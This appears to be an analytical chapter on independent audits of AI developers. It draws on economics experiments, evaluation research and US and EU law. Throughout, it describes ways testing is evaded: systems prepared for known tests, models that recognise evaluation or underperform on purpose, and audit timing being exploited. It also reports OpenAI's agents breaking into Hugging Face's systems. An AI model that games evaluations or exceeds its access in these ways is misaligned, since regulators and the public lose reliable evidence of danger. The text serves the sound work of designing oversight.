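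The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

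The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody checked the readings. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient, because the plants would hire them. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

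An effect of this size would change the release decision in the running example. Suppose an auditor chosen by the developer reports half of all fails as passes, so the probability of danger after a reported pass is 14.6%. If random assignment, central payment and checks cut those false passes by 80%, the probability would drop to 9.2%, which is low enough for general release.

These reforms remove the auditor's reason to please the client, but they don't stop the client from preparing for an audit. Under both systems, plants knew the date of each audit and could run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer could similarly submit a version of its system prepared for the test.

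### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The colleges measured the same pollutants, in the same places and by the same method as the auditors, so a large gap between the readings was suspicious. Two AI laboratories, however, can get very different scores from the same model if they use different harnesses or put different amounts of effort into elicitation. A regulator would have to fix the protocol before it could pay laboratories for accuracy. If both laboratories used the same faulty grader, the regulator would be paying them to agree on a wrong answer. AI is easier to audit in one respect, because a saved model stays the same between visits, unlike a factory's emissions.

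There are also far fewer auditors to choose from for AI than in the Gujarat experiment, which had 34 to 42 audit firms. If only three laboratories could test a leading AI system properly, each would have a one in three chance of being assigned any given developer, and might hope to sell that developer other services. Random assignment could also give a dangerous system to the laboratory worst at drawing out hidden abilities, which would make the system look safer.

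A 20% chance of a retest is a serious threat to an auditor who takes hundreds of readings. It is much less of a threat to someone deciding whether to slant a single report on a very valuable release, because they would have an 80% chance of avoiding a retest. But major releases are rare enough that a regulator could repeat part of the test for every one.

Finally, the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. An AI testing body without the power to stop a release might get more honest reports but no change in the systems. The evidence on incentives carries over best, because it concerns people who did the same job differently depending on who paid them.

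### Fixing the report in advance

An independent auditor still needs to know which results count. A regulator can require the developer to register the exact model, the tasks, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the scoring rule before the official test. This prevents hidden retries of that test and stops anyone from changing the scoring rule after seeing the answers. It also makes a missing result suspicious, because the regulator knows the test took place.

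The developer can still rehearse in private, which does real damage when it teaches the developer how to adjust the system to the test. Rehearsing only to decide whether to apply does less harm. Suppose every developer in the running example first runs the honest test privately and applies for a licence only if its system passes. Of 1,000 systems, 720 safe ones and 60 dangerous ones would pass and enter the official test. If the official run is independent of the rehearsal, 648 of the safe systems and 18 of the dangerous ones pass again, so only 2.7% of the systems that pass are dangerous. If developers instead kept rehearsing until they passed, all of them would apply and the figure would be the usual 7.7%.

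Registration also doesn't settle what a score means. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, and that outside experts review the justifications. For a claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability, they list three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm.
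- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

This turns a vague doubt about a report into separate claims that a regulator can investigate. It also shows how small doubts add up. Suppose the regulator thinks each of the three assumptions is 90% likely to hold, independently of the others, and that every system would pass if any of them failed. There is then a 73% chance that all three hold, and a pass lowers the probability of danger to 11.7%, which is slightly too high for general release.

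Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators could halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say nobody yet knows how to justify some of these assumptions for systems that might cause harm on their own initiative, so applying the rule strictly would stop a great deal of work. A regulator that finds this too severe could still use the list of assumptions to decide what to investigate first.

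In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every report state who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that each report state its justifications, assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (thorough) on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen gave no information on selection and payment, which mattered so much in Gujarat. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. A regulator can therefore use an audit card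 to judge how far to trust a source, but the card doesn't make the source more trustworthy.

### Private and randomised tests

A developer that knows the test can train its system for it and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse whether secrecy can prevent this. In their model, an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains its system, and the evaluator then runs the test. Neither side knows every task that matters to the public.

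Suppose the evaluator can test whether a system refuses to help with biological weapons and hacking, but has no test for fraud. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer gains nothing by making the system refuse to help with fraud. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule fully solves this problem. As long as the published tests leave something out, the developer's best choice is in some cases not the best one for the public.

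If the evaluator instead keeps its tests private and draws one at random, a developer that thinks fraud might be tested has a reason to work on all three tasks. The evaluator then gets better behaviour on fraud without having a fraud test, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. When the developer's beliefs about which task will be tested match how much each task matters, its best choice is also the best for the public.

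When those beliefs are wrong, the theorem limits the public's loss to 4*Bd*, where *B* is the largest possible gap between two systems' scores on any task and *d* measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the true importance of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can never exceed *B*, so this limit is useful only when *d* is below a quarter.

Secrecy also weakens with repeated testing, because the developer sees which tasks came up in each round and may notice that none involve fraud. If there are *N* possible tasks and the developer has seen *m* draws, the limit on the loss becomes 4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*). With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 draws a round, this limit exceeds *B* from the seventh round onward, and the theorem then provides no guarantee. With ten draws a round, the guarantee lasts for 33 rounds, but the scores are noisier. If a system's scores on individual tasks have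 a standard deviation of 30 points, its average over ten tasks has a standard error of about 9.5 points, compared with 4.2 for 50 tasks.

Writing new questions of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer is learning which kinds of task to expect. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator has to keep finding what its tests have missed and adding tests for it. They illustrate the trade-off with a partly simulated experiment based on an existing set of exam questions, so there is no evidence yet on how real developers respond.

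Private tests also make it harder to find faulty questions. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro by examining the public ones. A regulator that relies on a secret test needs someone other than the test's author to check the questions in confidence. If the model runs on the developer's computers during the test, the developer may be able to record the questions. A model that can recognise when it is being tested may also behave well on questions its developer has never seen.

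### How often to audit, and whether to announce it

A regulator doesn't have to audit a developer every time if the developer knows that an audit is possible. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how often to audit people who claim benefits or credit and may lie about their finances. Claimants have no incentive to lie if the chance of an audit times the penalty is at least as large as the gain from lying.

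The same arithmetic applies to a developer's claims about its system. Suppose general release is worth 10 to the developer, limited release is worth 4, and the penalty for a false claim is 20.

| What the system deserves | False claim | Gain from lying | Audit rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | General release | 6 | 30% |
| Refusal | General release | 10 | 50% |
| Refusal | Limited release | 4 | 20% |

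Das and colleagues prove that everyone who lies in their model chooses whichever false claim brings the greatest benefit after allowing for audits. A regulator that audits only claims for general release will therefore attract false claims for limited release. They also show that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditing agency worse off.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that an audit always exposes a lie. The honest test fails only 70% of dangerous systems, so the 30% audit rate in the table would have to rise to 43%, and the regulator would wrongly penalise one in ten of the safe systems it audited. The second is that there are so many claimants that no single one affects the pattern of claims. The result that an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to that pattern depends on this assumption, but with five developers, one of them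 could affect the pattern.

Once a system is on the market, regulators also have to decide when to audit it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor who checks only some rounds. They distinguish two ways a false figure can go undetected. The company can misreport only in rounds without an audit, or it can base its figure on so little data that the auditor can't tell a false figure from bad luck.

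The second problem arises because auditors must allow for chance error. Suppose a company reports that its system refuses 80% of harmful requests, when the true rate is 75%. If the report is based on 1,000 requests, an auditor using the usual 95% margin allows a gap of 2.5 points and catches the exaggeration. If it is based on 100 requests, the margin is 7.8 points and the auditor misses the exaggeration, even when checking every round. Requiring at least 500 requests narrows the margin to 3.5 points, which is enough for the auditor to catch it.

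More data doesn't help against a company that knows the audit schedule. In the simulations, a company that reported honestly in audited rounds and exaggerated in the others showed no discrepancy, so a rule that increased auditing after a suspicious result was never triggered. Choosing the rounds at random made no difference if the auditor published the dates. When the auditor kept them private, the company could no longer limit its exaggeration to unaudited rounds.

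If an auditor secretly picks 4 of 12 rounds to check and always recognises a false figure in those rounds, a company that misreports once has a one in three chance of being caught. The chance rises to 75% if it misreports in three rounds and 97% if it does so in six. A secret schedule therefore usually catches repeated misreporting but will probably miss a single false figure, even one reported at an important moment such as a release.

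Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An honest company that goes through 12 independent audits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Burnat and Davidson find that correcting for this limits false alarms but delays detection of some real misreporting. They chose simulation settings that would trigger each problem, so their results show how the problems work, not how common they are.

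### When the auditor can see only part of the system

Companies often have legitimate reasons to limit what an auditor sees, such as the privacy of the people in the data. Differential privacy protects these people by adding random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's data was included. The total amount of information released is limited, so making one statistic more precise requires making another less precise.

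*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows which statistics the auditor can see clearly and puts its safety work there. In the paper's example, a system can cause three kinds of harm, each equal to 1 if the developer does nothing. The auditor considers the first kind three times as important as each of the others.

| Auditor's attention | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 | Total, with harm 1 counted three times |
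|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.19 |
| Mostly on harm 1 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the first harm reduces the weighted total by about 5%. But the developer does less about the other two, so the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59. A regulator that agrees to leave part of a system unobserved should expect the developer to notice. Burnat and Davidson prove that uneven attention worsens their measure of poorly observed harm in a simple symmetric case, and they give a counterexample to the idea that attention should always be proportional to harm. Their own method for dividing attention reduced that measure by 5 to 44% in preliminary simulations.

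Trade secrets are the more common reason for limiting access. An auditor may see only a model's answers, or may also see the probabilities it gave to different words or its internal activations, which are the numbers passed between the network's layers as it computes an answer. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each level of access adds by training small networks as auditors and varying their access, number of queries and size.

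The most helpful resources depended on the task. To estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, the auditor mainly needed more queries and a larger network, and looking inside the classifier added little. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is an average of the classifier's outputs.

Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second task, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). With only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it made. Adding the raw value behind each prediction raised the auditor's score by 0.08 on average, and two of the three internal layers added a further 0.06 and 0.05.

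The third task was to distinguish lies from honest replies by four large language models, which lied only when instructed to deceive. The table shows the average score on the same scale.

| What the auditor could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No internal activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped the audit more than thirty times as many replies did, and access to further layers added almost nothing. A company that refuses full access could therefore offer access to one layer with little loss in the quality of this audit.

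The same auditors did far worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. Training on more data often lowered scores on these unfamiliar lies, probably because the auditor had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. A regulator that suspects a model of deliberately underperforming on tests would be facing an unfamiliar kind of deception, so a clean result from such a tool should change its estimate only slightly. These results come from simulations, and better methods might detect more with the same access.

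Goyal and colleagues also describe a real investigation in which the investigators had little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

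One response is to place evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see far more than outsiders, including how many times the developer ran a test. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a few embedded evaluators would be less independent than a larger group of outsiders. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who believe that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can counteract this, but only if someone other than the client sets them.

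### What the rules require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. That month, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law to require an outside audit. From 2028, companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit includes an assessment of the company's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the models. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could still receive a good report.

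| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Repeat checks | None by an outside agency | 20% of readings | None specified |
| What the regulator receives | The report | The report | A redacted report |

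Illinois law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the law doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor.

The Act is stronger on access. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials get less access than the auditor, since DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report.

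The Act doesn't require developers to disclose every run of a test. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. A ban on materially misleading statements might cover a report that hides failed attempts, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. By Das and colleagues' arithmetic, a $3 million penalty can't deter a false claim worth more than that to the developer, even if the state catches every false claim.

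California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines narrowly as those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, partly because the definition covers a model's behaviour only outside an evaluation. Yet misbehaviour during an evaluation is some of the most useful evidence a regulator could have.

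Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a software interface, or to its source code. Because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator, this removes the conflict of interest that remains in Illinois. But the Commission may use this power only when a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It doesn't have to test each new model before release.
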